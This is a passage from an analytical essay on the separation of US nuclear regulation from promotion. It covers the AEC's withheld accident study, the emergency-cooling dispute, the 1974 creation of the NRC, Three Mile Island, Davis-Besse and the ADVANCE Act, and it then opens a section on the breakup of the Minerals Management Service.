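The clean record made a risk above 1 in 500 per reactor per year implausible, but it couldn't show that the risk was lower. At that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors could expect two catastrophes a year. The firm believed the real risk was smaller. Clifford Beck, the deputy director of regulation, who led the update, cited expert opinion that it might be as low as one in a billion. That is two million times lower than the limit the data supported, so most of the case for safety rested on engineering judgment.

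The AEC had reasons to dislike both high and low estimates of the damage. High estimates would help people fighting particular reactors, and the coal industry, which resented federal support for a competitor. But if the team assumed that the containment worked, the estimated damage would be so small that Congress might see no need to extend the Price-Anderson Act. Officials in the reactor development division wanted Brookhaven to use milder assumptions. Beck suggested first publishing a short summary without numbers, then a technical report some months later. He also showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, whose chairman suggested sending Congress only a brief statement.

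One commissioner, John Palfrey, argued in March 1965 for publishing the study. The AEC was considering reactors near large cities while asking Congress to protect reactor manufacturers and operators from the cost of an accident. Palfrey pointed out that this amounted to saying the public could bear the risk but the companies could not. He thought withholding the study would make the AEC look even worse, but he later went along with the other commissioners.

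After showing Holifield a draft, Seaborg sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter on June 18. He wrote, without giving figures, that a major accident had become less likely since 1957 but could do substantially more damage. Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report on the study. When David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey answered that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". This was true only in that the AEC had never finished its drafts. In October Pesonen accused the agency in *The Nation* of suppressing the drafts.

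Walker concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear power had compromised its regulation, although he also thinks reactor engineers would have learned little from the update. The episode doesn't prove that a separate agency would have been candid, because Beck worked for the regulatory staff, which had been under its own director since 1961, and Holifield endorsed the letter on behalf of Congress. But a separate regulator would at least have had no duty to get the Price-Anderson Act extended.

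### The dispute over emergency cooling

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. In smaller reactors, engineers had counted on the containment building to hold the radioactive material if the core melted. By 1966 they realized that a melting core in the new, larger reactors might break through the containment, so the public's safety depended much more on emergency cooling.

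The AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, under Milton Shaw, decided which experiments to run on these systems. Shaw also led development of the breeder, which the commissioners and the Joint Committee considered the agency's most important civilian project. When money became tight in the late 1960s, he shifted safety spending from ordinary water-cooled reactors to breeders. Spending on water-cooled reactor research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while utilities were building dozens of these reactors. The regulatory staff pressed for results it could use in licensing, but sometimes could not even find out what a project would cost or when it would finish. A large test reactor in Idaho fell years behind schedule, partly because of a weak contractor and a design change. The White House's budget office also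 limited total spending, and its staff asked why the AEC needed more safety research if it was already licensing reactors as safe.

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a commercial reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant, but about 90% of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The tests didn't show that real systems would fail, because the apparatus had only one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, which gave the coolant more ways to reach the core. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the calculations that manufacturers and the AEC used to predict how emergency cooling would work.

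Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory raised a second doubt. Manufacturers held that the metal tubes around the fuel would survive as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F. The researchers found that the metal became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Brittle tubes might shatter, and the core could then collapse and block the cooling water.

Price told the expert panel in March 1971 that his staff was no longer sure the emergency cooling was adequate in several plants awaiting permits or licenses. He appointed a task force under Stephen Hanauer, his technical adviser, and tried to avoid public discussion until it reported. Hanauer soon learned that eight of the twelve researchers supporting the Idaho test program were about to lose their jobs. Workers had taken the test apparatus apart to build a better one, and there was no money to put it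 back together.

The Joint Committee was pressing the AEC to license plants faster, and the AEC did not tell the committee about the tests until two committee members heard of the problem on a visit to Idaho. On May 26 the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page. On June 19, before the task force had finished its work, the AEC issued interim rules, including a 2,300°F limit on the temperature of the tubes. Walker attributes the hurry mainly to politics. The AEC faced hearings before the Joint Committee, needed to reassure its licensing boards, and wanted to protect President Nixon's new breeder reactor program.

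The rules did not end the dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists called for a halt to new operating licenses, and the head of nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge told the AEC that his own staff had doubts. In December 1971 a licensing board decided it lacked the information to license the Indian Point 2 reactor, north of New York City. The AEC then held a national hearing on the rules, which began in January 1972, ran into 1973 and included more than a hundred days of testimony. Lawyers and scientists for citizen groups cross-examined the AEC's witnesses, and engineers from the agency's own laboratories testified that they were not convinced. At the end of 1973 the AEC lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F. That year it also took safety research away from Shaw's division but kept the work on the development side of the agency.

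Walker judged that the engineering problems were real but solvable, and that the AEC's attempts to hide them did more harm than the failed tests. The dispute also gave critics a better argument for separation than the earlier episodes had. In 1956 and 1965 the AEC withheld information it had. In 1970 the regulators themselves lacked information, even though they worked in a separate office, because officials with a different mission had decided how much research to do.

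### Energy policy and the 1974 act

The reorganization that abolished the AEC began as a plan to combine energy programs. In March 1971 Nixon proposed a Department of Natural Resources, which would have controlled policy and funding for the AEC's research and development. The AEC would have kept its operating functions and its identity. In June 1973 he proposed instead to move the AEC's laboratories and most other federal energy research into a new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) and leave licensing to a separate commission. That autumn Arab oil producers cut off exports to the United States. In a televised address on November 7, Nixon asked Congress to take up ERDA ahead of the rest of his reorganization so that the country could become self-sufficient in energy.

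Holifield sponsored the House bill. By then he chaired the House Government Operations Committee and was still one of the strongest supporters of nuclear power in Congress. Nixon had endorsed the breeder reactor in 1971 partly to win Holifield's help with reorganization.

The order in which officials listed the bill's purposes also suggests that energy was their first priority. In its June 1974 report, the Senate Committee on Government Operations said the bill's first purpose was to consolidate scattered energy research and its second was to improve nuclear regulation. It called separating regulation from promotion an "additional purpose", a response to growing criticism of the conflict between the AEC's two roles. On October 10, the day before President Ford signed the bill, Roy Ash, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, summarized it for him in a memorandum, which is in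 the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) file. Ash listed consolidation first, separation second, and a council to coordinate energy policy third.

Ash explained that moving the AEC's research programs to ERDA would accomplish the first two purposes together, by giving ERDA a core of scientists and laboratories and leaving the regulators on their own. In the administration's original bill, the new regulator was little more than what remained of the AEC. The sitting AEC commissioners would have run it without the Senate confirming them again, and its staff would have kept their old organization under a new name.

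The Senate committee wanted a stronger regulator, partly because it expected the regulator to have far more work. The AEC predicted that the country would go from 43 reactors to 1,000 by 2000. Companies would also handle large amounts of plutonium, and an internal AEC study had called the existing protection against theft "entirely inadequate". Regulation received 14% of the money for civilian reactor development and regulation in 1974, up from under 4% in 1969, but the committee still considered this too little.

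Most likely, the energy shortage determined when Congress split the AEC, and the AEC's loss of credibility helped keep licensing out of the new energy agency. Neither the conflict of interest nor the shortage alone seems enough to explain the split. Congress had heard complaints about the conflict since 1956 without acting on them, and Nixon's 1971 plan shows that the government could have combined energy research without creating a separate regulator.

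### What each agency received

Ash estimated that ERDA would have $4.193 billion and 7,124 employees in its first fiscal year, and the NRC about $140 million and 1,900 employees. ERDA would have about thirty times as much money and nearly four times as many staff. ERDA's budget included about $1.5 billion for military work, but its staff figure left out some 85,000 people who worked for contractors at the AEC's laboratories and factories and would now work for ERDA. According to the Senate committee's figures, about 90% of ERDA's budget came from programs that had belonged to the AEC.

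Most of the increase in the regulators' operating budget was $53 million for safety research, not for more licensing or inspection. The development side of the AEC had previously managed this research.

### The regulator's own research office

The research office the Senate committee added to the administration's bill addressed the problem Price had faced with Shaw's division. The office's director would have the same rank as the officials in charge of reactor safety and nuclear materials, and would report directly to the commissioners. The committee expected most of the 54 people who managed reactor safety research at the AEC to move to the new office, though ERDA could keep those it needed to develop new reactors.

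Congress kept the research office in the final act, but the 54 managers had never run experiments themselves. Contractors did that, mostly in the laboratories that went to ERDA.

### Who still had doubts?

By 1974 the split had little organized opposition in government. The Senate committee approved the bill by ten votes to none. The AEC recommended that Ford sign it. Twelve other agencies were consulted, not counting the budget office, and none objected. AEC officials had resisted a separate regulator for most of two decades, but this bill kept their laboratories together and gave them a larger mission, which may have made it easier to accept.

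Environmental and citizen groups were more worried, although they had long complained about the AEC's conflict of interest. They expected ERDA to favor nuclear power over other energy sources because so many of its people and programs would come from the AEC. They had some reason to, since the administration's request for 1975 allotted 40% of the money for civilian energy research to nuclear fission, and nearly two-thirds of that to the breeder. Separating the regulators would not change these priorities. The committee added a warning against giving any technology unwarranted priority. Its bill also guaranteed each of ERDA's civilian divisions at least 7% of the civilian research money until Congress adopted a policy for non-nuclear energy.

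The same groups wanted to be able to check the regulator's work. The committee's bill would have required the new commission to give its technical reports to citizens who challenged a license, and to respond to good-faith requests for new studies. If the commission refused, those citizens could have appealed to a federal court.

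## What did the split change in the regulation of nuclear power?

When the NRC began work in January 1975, it took over the AEC's duty to regulate nuclear power but not its duty to promote it. It also took over the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and unfinished license reviews, so its early record gives some idea of how much difference a new mandate can make when nearly everything else about an agency stays the same.

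### A new mandate for the old staff

AEC commissioners, who were also responsible for developing the nuclear industry, could overrule their safety staff. From 1975, the final decision belonged to NRC commissioners, who had no duty to promote reactors. The NRC's own short history concludes that development priorities were less likely to override the new agency's safety judgments. The NRC could also commission its own safety research. According to a post by the NRC's historian, both the nuclear industry and its opponents welcomed the new agency, for different reasons, and it has had trouble satisfying both ever since.

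The NRC also handled an embarrassing study more openly than the AEC, which had kept the alarming accident study of 1964–65 from the public. In 1972 the AEC had asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability of a severe reactor accident. His team used fault trees, diagrams that start from a failure and work back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The NRC published the result in October 1975. According to its summary, nuclear power was very safe compared with fires, dam failures or airplane crashes. Critics inside and outside the agency objected that the team had missed some of the ways an accident could happen and that its data did not support the summary. In January 1979, more than three years after publishing the study, the NRC publicly withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

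Much of the daily work stayed the same. The same people reviewed applications in the same two steps and, as at the AEC, regulated equipment more closely than the people who operated it. By 1979 the country had 72 operating reactors and another 92 with construction permits, many of which the AEC had issued.

The first serious accident came nine weeks after the NRC opened. On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks near electrical cables with a lit candle and set fire to a polyurethane seal. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors it affected. The plant had backup systems, but a single fire could damage both a system and its backup, which is called a common-mode failure. The NRC responded with new fire protection rules. The accident is weak evidence for or against the split,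 because the plant was designed while the AEC was still the regulator.

### Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a relief valve at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

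President Jimmy Carter appointed twelve people under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. They published their conclusions that October in *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The containment had held, and the amount of radiation that escaped was small. One estimate put the expected number of extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles at 0.7. If such deaths are rare and independent, the chance of having none at all is

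e^(−0.7) ≈ 0.50

and the chance of exactly one is about 0.35. Some 325,000 of the same people would eventually die of cancer from other causes, so nobody could ever detect the difference. The investigators considered severe but short-lived mental stress the main health effect. They put the financial cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

The AEC and its critics had spent years arguing about what would happen if the largest pipe in a reactor broke. Safety equipment has to respond to such a break automatically, because people don't have time to act. Three Mile Island began with a small leak, which left the operators time to act, and their actions made the accident worse. The Kemeny Commission thought that regulators and companies had been so preoccupied with large breaks that they neglected small ones, along with the training and control rooms operators would need to handle them.

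### What the Kemeny Commission found at the NRC

Kemeny and his colleagues reported that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, especially among senior officials below the commissioners. They found the agency so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not put safety first. A sitting NRC commissioner told them that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

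The investigators cited several NRC practices as evidence. The NRC could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected many plants, and could then license each of those plants without solving it. In 1976, while the NRC was reviewing the operating license for Three Mile Island's second unit, the agency's outside advisory panel recommended further study of several possible accidents before the plant entered commercial operation. The staff labeled the matter generic, and the plant got its license two years later with the matter still unresolved. The NRC was also reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants it had already licensed, a habit the investigators also thought it had inherited from the AEC. As early as 1975, the NRC had considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the trade association that had seen drafts of the AEC's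 accident study, opposed the requirement, and the NRC delayed it. During the accident at Three Mile Island, the control room could not display the full range of core temperatures.

Two-step licensing also caused trouble. A company could get a construction permit without complete plans, so the full safety review came years later, after the company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars. The Kemeny Commission thought this could make the NRC reluctant to order major changes. Unlike the AEC, the NRC had no stake in these plants, but its officials evidently still found it hard to ask for expensive changes to a finished one.

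Other failures had no obvious connection with promotion. The NRC applied strict review only to equipment labeled "safety-related". The relief valve at Three Mile Island did not have the label because operators could close a second valve behind it, and the second valve did not have it because the relief valve was in front.

In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted the emergency cooling during an incident similar to the later accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC listed the incident under valve malfunctions in its published account and left out what the operators had done. One NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get his superiors to take up the problem. He then went directly to two of the commissioners, who thought it deserved attention, but they met only a week before the accident at Three Mile Island. The companies did no better. An engineer at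 Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor systems for both plants, warned his firm in writing 13 months before the accident, but nobody sent operators new instructions.

It is hard to judge how much of this was the AEC's legacy. The emphasis on licensing and the tolerance of unsolved problems fit the description of a promotional outlook, but they also fit Biber's argument that agencies favor what they can count, which would apply to any agency that issues licenses, whatever its history. The inspector's five months look more like ordinary bureaucratic failure. The investigators found that the NRC's main offices rarely exchanged information and that the five commissioners were unsure what their own job was. Still, four years and a clear statute had not been enough to change how the NRC's staff thought about safety.

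### The proposed remedy

The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency. The administrator would serve a substantial term and have wide power to reorganize the staff, but the president could remove the administrator at will. A separate committee of up to 15 people would oversee the agency and report to the president and Congress at least once a year. The agency would have to presume in favor of a possible safety improvement unless the costs clearly outweighed the benefits.

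The plan would have reduced the NRC's independence from the president to improve its management. Kemeny and his colleagues doubted that five people deciding together could run an agency or handle an emergency. They evidently worried less about political pressure than Congress had in 1974.

Carter and Congress kept the five commissioners rather than replacing them with a single administrator, but a 1980 reorganization plan gave the chairman more authority over the staff and over emergencies. The NRC adopted more of the practical advice. It tightened the training and testing of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site, and set up an office to look for patterns in reports from operating plants. It also required each plant to have an emergency plan for the surrounding 10 miles, and it issued no new operating licenses until February 1980. The agency survived an attempt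 to dismantle it in the early 1980s, as Wellock and Boyle recount.

### Stricter oversight and the reaction to it

After Three Mile Island, the NRC focused more on plants already running. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of NRC reform attempts published by an organization that favors new energy technology. Plant operators complained as early as 1981 that the stream of new requirements was distracting them from safety. In 1994 several utilities paid the consulting firm Towers Perrin to assess the agency. The firm found the written rules adequate but thought that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In its survey, 41% of plant employees reported that the NRC had retaliated when they did not go along with its requests. The utilities had an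 interest in the result, but the NRC's own inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the issues that mattered most for safety.

Others thought the agency was too lenient. In 1997 Congress's auditors criticized it for not making plants correct safety deficiencies and for tolerating declining performance at some plants. Both complaints could be right, since an inspector can pursue trivial violations at one plant and miss a serious problem at another.

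The industry's complaint had more effect. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it concentrated on the largest risks and judged plants by their results. The NRC suspended its oversight program and, after consulting the industry, introduced a new one in 2000. Under the new program, the agency graded problems at each plant by their importance for safety and responded accordingly. Both the industry and a former head of the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised it. The episode showed the agency that Congress could punish it for being too strict, even though its statute gave it no promotional role.

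### Davis-Besse and the owner's costs

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the six-inch-thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had been leaking through cracked tubes for several years and eating away the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's water there, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted.

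The NRC had nearly closed the plant a few months earlier. In August 2001, after inspectors found cracked tubes at another plant, it asked the owners of similar reactors either to inspect their tubes by December 31 or to explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March, when it planned to shut the plant down for refueling anyway. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until February 16.

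The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, investigated that decision and found in December 2002 that it was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. He pointed out that one of the agency's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on plant owners. He also thought the staff had come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law allowed them to close one if they lacked reasonable assurance that it was safe.

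The commissioners rejected nearly all of this. Their chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the staff had considered safety first and agreed unanimously that the extra weeks posed no significant concern. When workers inspected the tubes, the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the staff by the cavity, since nobody at the agency had known about it when they made their decision. The commissioners accepted only that the staff should have documented their reasoning sooner and understood the company's temporary precautions better.

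Meserve was right that the staff were deciding about cracks, not corrosion. But *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), makes his claim that safety had come first harder to accept. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. The NRC had no guidance on when to close a plant, so it used its rules for amending licenses instead, and did not always follow them. It did not explain its decision for more than a year.

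The NRC had also missed the corrosion. Its inspector at the plant saw rust and boric acid on the vessel head during a shutdown in 2000 but did not recognize their significance. Headquarters considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* report made 51 recommendations.

Bell did not show that anyone at the NRC wanted to promote nuclear power. Reducing burdens was a reasonable goal for a regulator, and it is hard to say how much it influenced people who also believed the plant was safe. But a company can easily state the cost of an early shutdown, while the benefit of preventing an unlikely accident is uncertain. Even a regulator with no promotional role may therefore favor the company when it weighs the two.

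### Did reactors become safer?

Core damage is too rare to be a direct measure of safety. One commercial power reactor's core partly melted under each agency: Fermi, near Detroit, under the AEC in 1966, and Three Mile Island under the NRC in 1979. At Fermi, two of the 103 fuel assemblies melted without releasing radiation. No commercial reactor in the United States has had a similar accident since 1979, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years. By the method the AEC's consultants used in the 1960s, this record makes an annual risk above 1 in 1,500 per reactor implausible, but it does not establish how much lower the true risk is.

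Regulators also study accident precursors, events that could have damaged a reactor core if something else had gone wrong. Examples are Browns Ferry in 1975 and Davis-Besse in 1977 and 2002. The 2002 event happened after two decades of improvement elsewhere in the industry, so good averages did not rule out a serious problem at a single plant.

Routine measures give a more favorable picture. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it generates as a share of what it would generate running constantly at full power. Unplanned shutdowns and slow refueling or repairs lower it. According to Longstreth and colleagues, American plants averaged just over 60% in the 1980s, behind France and Japan at 68% and Germany at 74%. By 2000, American plants had begun to exceed 90%. A plant that improves from 60% to 90% generates 50% more electricity without new construction.

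Workers' exposure to radiation has fallen too. The NRC adds up the doses of everyone who works at a reactor and gives the total in person-rem, so 100 workers who each receive one rem add up to 100 person-rem. The agency's annual reports for 1999, 2008, 2016 and 2023 give these averages for light-water reactors, the ordinary commercial type.

| Year | Average dose per reactor (person-rem) | Change since 1999 |
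|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 131 | — |
| 2008 | 88 | −33% |
| 2016 | 54 | −59% |
| 2023 | 60 | −54% |

Exposure is a better measure of how well companies plan maintenance than of how likely an accident is, and most of the decline in the table came more than thirty years after the split.

The improvement in the 1980s and 1990s is also poor evidence for separation. The NRC was four years old when Three Mile Island showed that its inspections, operator exams and handling of warnings were inadequate. Capacity factors rose only after the accident had changed what the NRC required and led the companies to found INPO, an institute that inspects its members' plants. Utilities earn more when a plant runs without interruption, so they had a financial reason to improve regardless of what the government did. We can't observe how the industry would have performed if the AEC had not been split.

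The split may still have helped indirectly. An agency whose budget and reputation depended on new reactors might have found it harder to stop issuing licenses for most of a year, or to move its attention from new plants to old ones.

### Did the NRC stop reactors from being built?

Many supporters of nuclear power think the split went wrong in the opposite way, by creating a regulator that gets no credit for the electricity that nuclear plants generate. Jack Devanney, a critic of the NRC, makes a version of this argument in *TMI Lessons*. He objects that the reforms proposed after the Three Mile Island accident only rearranged the organization chart and left the agency with no reason to care whether society gets cheap, clean power.

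Two reactors on one site in Pennsylvania seem to support him. Beaver Valley 1 received its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating license about six years later, in July 1976. For Beaver Valley 2, the same process took more than thirteen years, from May 1974 to August 1987. Delays like this are expensive partly because of interest. If a company has borrowed $1 billion at 10% and has to wait six more years to sell any electricity, it will owe about $1.77 billion. The NRC repeatedly changed its requirements during construction, and some companies had to redo finished work. After 1978, US utilities did not order another reactor for decades.

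Licensing had already slowed before the NRC existed, however, when the AEC still had a duty to promote nuclear power and badly wanted the plants built. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold in that period, while its staff grew by half. A federal court then required the agency to analyze the environmental effects of each license, which added about two years to the cases it was considering.

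Reactor orders also fell sharply after 1973, when demand for electricity fell and construction costs rose, according to an online history of the agency, *U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. A utility that expected to sell less electricity had little use for a large reactor, whoever regulated it. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, no utility had ordered a reactor for about a year. After the accident, some companies canceled plants under construction, and others finished theirs in the 1980s, later and at greater cost than planned.

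The NRC rarely refused to license a plant that a company had completed. In August 1980 it issued its first full-power license since the Three Mile Island accident, and it granted more than 40 others over the next nine years. In the most bitter cases, state governments opposed the plants. New York refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, although the NRC had licensed the plant to run at low power. The NRC was partly responsible, because its rule relied on states to cooperate, so a state could obstruct a plant by refusing.

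The attempt to revive nuclear construction in the 2000s is perhaps a better test, because by then the NRC wanted the work. Its budget grew from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010, and its staff from 3,100 to over 4,000. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. But a recession reduced demand, shale drilling made gas cheap, and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan revived public fear. In 2008 companies applied to build two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at Summer in South Carolina, and the NRC licensed all four in 2012. The owners of Summer gave up partway through construction. The Vogtle reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, so construction took far longer than licensing. New safety and security requirements added to the cost and the risk of delay, but the industry had also lost many of its suppliers and skilled workers.

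Critics often cite the rule that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" as typical of an agency concerned only with safety. The rule is based on the assumption that any dose, however small, may cause some harm. Scientists disagree about whether very low doses do, and opponents of the rule argue that companies spend more on reducing them than the reduction is worth. But Longstreth and colleagues date the rule to 1972, three years before the NRC opened, so it came from the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

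The evidence supports part of the complaint. Changing rules and long reviews made some reactors more expensive, and an agency that does not have to account for lost electricity will probably give it too little weight. The complaint is a much weaker argument against the split itself, because delays grew quickly under the AEC and the reactor market collapsed for reasons that would have affected any regulator. A combined agency would also have faced strong pressure to tighten its rules after an accident like Three Mile Island.

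### The ADVANCE Act of 2024

By the 2020s members of both parties in Congress wanted more reactors, and many of them thought earlier reforms had not gone far enough. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which made it easier for the NRC to hire staff and reduced the fees the agency charges developers of advanced reactors. For 2025 the NRC set their rate at $148 per hour of staff time, less than half its rate for other work.

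The act also required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would "not unnecessarily limit" the safe use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Under the old statement, the agency licensed and regulated radioactive materials to protect the public. The NRC adopted the new statement on January 24, 2025, some months before an executive order increased White House control over the agency. The new statement still begins with public health and safety, but adds that the NRC protects them by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

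Whether this restores a promotional role depends on how the staff read it. Unlike the AEC, the NRC still has no duty to develop reactors, pay for them or find customers for them. A regulator can be told not to impose useless restrictions and still have safety as its only mission, and the Kemeny Commission wanted the agency to explain how it weighed safety against cost. "Enabling deployment" goes further because it gives the staff a second goal, and progress toward it is much easier to count than accidents avoided. The commission also proposed in 1979 a presumption in favor of the safer option in close cases, but the new mission statement doesn't include one.

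## Why was the Minerals Management Service broken up in 2010?

Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS while oil was still flowing into the Gulf of Mexico and before anyone had finished investigating the accident. He said he did so because the agency's missions conflicted. Over the next eight months, investigators found several problems at the agency, only some of which were due to conflicting missions.

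### One bureau for leasing, safety and revenue

James Watt, President Reagan's first interior secretary, created MMS by order in January 1982. Congress never established it by statute, so its director did not need Senate approval.

An oil company dealt with MMS at every stage of offshore drilling. MMS planned lease sales five years ahead and auctioned the right to drill in blocks of seabed. The winner submitted an exploration plan and then applied for a permit for each well. MMS engineers reviewed the applications, inspectors flew to the rigs by helicopter, and other staff collected the lease payments and royalties. According to the Interior Department, MMS had collected more than $210 billion from offshore and onshore minerals since 1982. By 2010 it was collecting $13 billion a year, about 95% of the department's revenue.

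Federal law told the Interior Department to make the seabed available for "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards". In January 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, appointed by President Obama, concluded that MMS had come to favor development over safeguards. The commission blamed political demand for lease revenue and pressure from companies for quick permits. The White House had added to the pressure in 2001, when President George W. Bush ordered federal agencies to expedite energy projects.

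### Misconduct in the royalty office

Companies usually pay royalties in money, but MMS accepted some in oil and gas, which an office in Denver then sold. In September 2008 the department's inspector general, Earl Devaney, reported in *OIG Investigations of MMS Employees* that nearly a third of this office's staff had taken gifts from oil and gas companies between 2002 and 2006. Two of them had done so on at least 135 occasions. Some employees used illegal drugs, and two had brief sexual relationships with people from the industry. The office had also looked into getting a formal exemption from the government's ethics rules.

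In a related case, the head of MMS's revenue division arranged a consulting contract for an assistant who was about to retire. The assistant drafted the contract's statement of work while still at MMS, then left, founded a company and won the contract. He later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge.

These employees sold oil or ran contracts and had no part in regulating drilling, so the conflict between promotion and safety does not explain any of this. Devaney partly blamed the office's reporting line, which bypassed the senior manager in Denver and ran to an official 1,500 miles away in Washington. In *Testimony of Earl E. Devaney* (2008), he told Congress that most of the office's staff had not taken part and that his findings did not implicate all of MMS. Salazar ended the program before the spill.

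MMS also made a costlier mistake in drafting leases, which, according to the National Commission, was costing the government tens of billions of dollars in revenue. That makes it harder to believe that MMS simply sacrificed safety for money, since an agency focused only on revenue would presumably have written its leases more carefully.

### Gifts from companies to inspectors

On May 25, 2010, five weeks after the explosion, acting inspector general Mary Kendall (2010) released *Island Operating Company, et. al*, an investigation of the MMS district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. She had planned to release it later but decided the spill made it urgent. Her investigators found that inspectors had commonly accepted meals and free entry to shooting contests from the companies they inspected. Two inspectors had flown to a college football game in Atlanta on a private plane with a manager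 from an offshore company. One of them told an oil company employee by e-mail that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He later denied ever doing a favor in return for a gift. The investigators also found that in June and July 2008 an MMS inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there.

Most of the gifts were given before January 2007, when MMS fired a regional supervisor for accepting gifts. Gift-taking then declined sharply, which suggests that ordinary discipline worked.

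In *Testimony of Mary L. Kendall* (2010), Kendall told Congress that she worried more about how easily people moved between the oil industry and the government. Many of the inspectors and company employees had known each other since childhood. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," the Lake Charles district manager told her investigators.

This is regulatory capture on a small scale, and it can happen without a dual mandate. A bureau responsible only for safety would still need people who understood oil platforms and would probably hire them from the same towns. Kendall warned that the new agencies might absorb MMS's weaknesses.

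### Too few inspectors, with too little training

Ten days after the explosion, Salazar asked three senior officials, including Kendall, to review how the department oversaw offshore drilling. Their staff interviewed more than 140 employees. The Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) shows that MMS inspectors were spread thinly in the Gulf, where 55 covered about 3,000 facilities, or roughly one for every 54. On the Pacific coast, five inspectors covered 23 facilities.

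A management consultant had warned MMS about staffing in 2007. Since the early 1980s offshore oil production had risen by 185%, while the staff had shrunk by 36%. Production per employee had therefore grown by a factor of

2.85/0.64 ≈ 4.5

Inspectors at the Minerals Management Service had no formal training program and took no certification exam. Almost half of those who answered a survey thought their training was insufficient, and some relied on company employees to explain the equipment they were inspecting. They rarely arrived unannounced. Inspectors worked alone on 41% of inspections in 2009. Most of those interviewed thought that working in pairs would make it harder for companies to talk them out of reporting violations.

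Engineers who reviewed permits were also overloaded. In the New Orleans district, applications to change a permit rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009. Some companies called one district office after another until they found an engineer who would approve what they wanted.

Fines were too small to matter much. The maximum was $35,000 per violation per day, while many companies spent $500,000 to $1 million a day to run a facility. In 2009 inspectors in the Gulf recorded 2,298 violations, and MMS considered fines for 87 of them. It collected $919,000 in fines that year, less than a hundredth of one percent of its annual revenue from minerals. Inspectors also had a stronger penalty, shutting down a facility, which they used 121 times.

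The dual mandate may not explain all of this, even though it fits the two-task model. The National Commission found that the combined budget for leasing, environmental review and regulation had stagnated or shrunk for twenty years while deepwater production boomed, so the leasing staff were not obviously getting the money that inspectors lacked. An agency with both jobs can also train its inspectors properly. The Bureau of Land Management leases federal land for drilling and inspects the wells, and it put its inspectors through more than a year of training and an exam. Splitting an agency also doesn't add inspectors unless Congress pays for them.

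### Rules written by the industry

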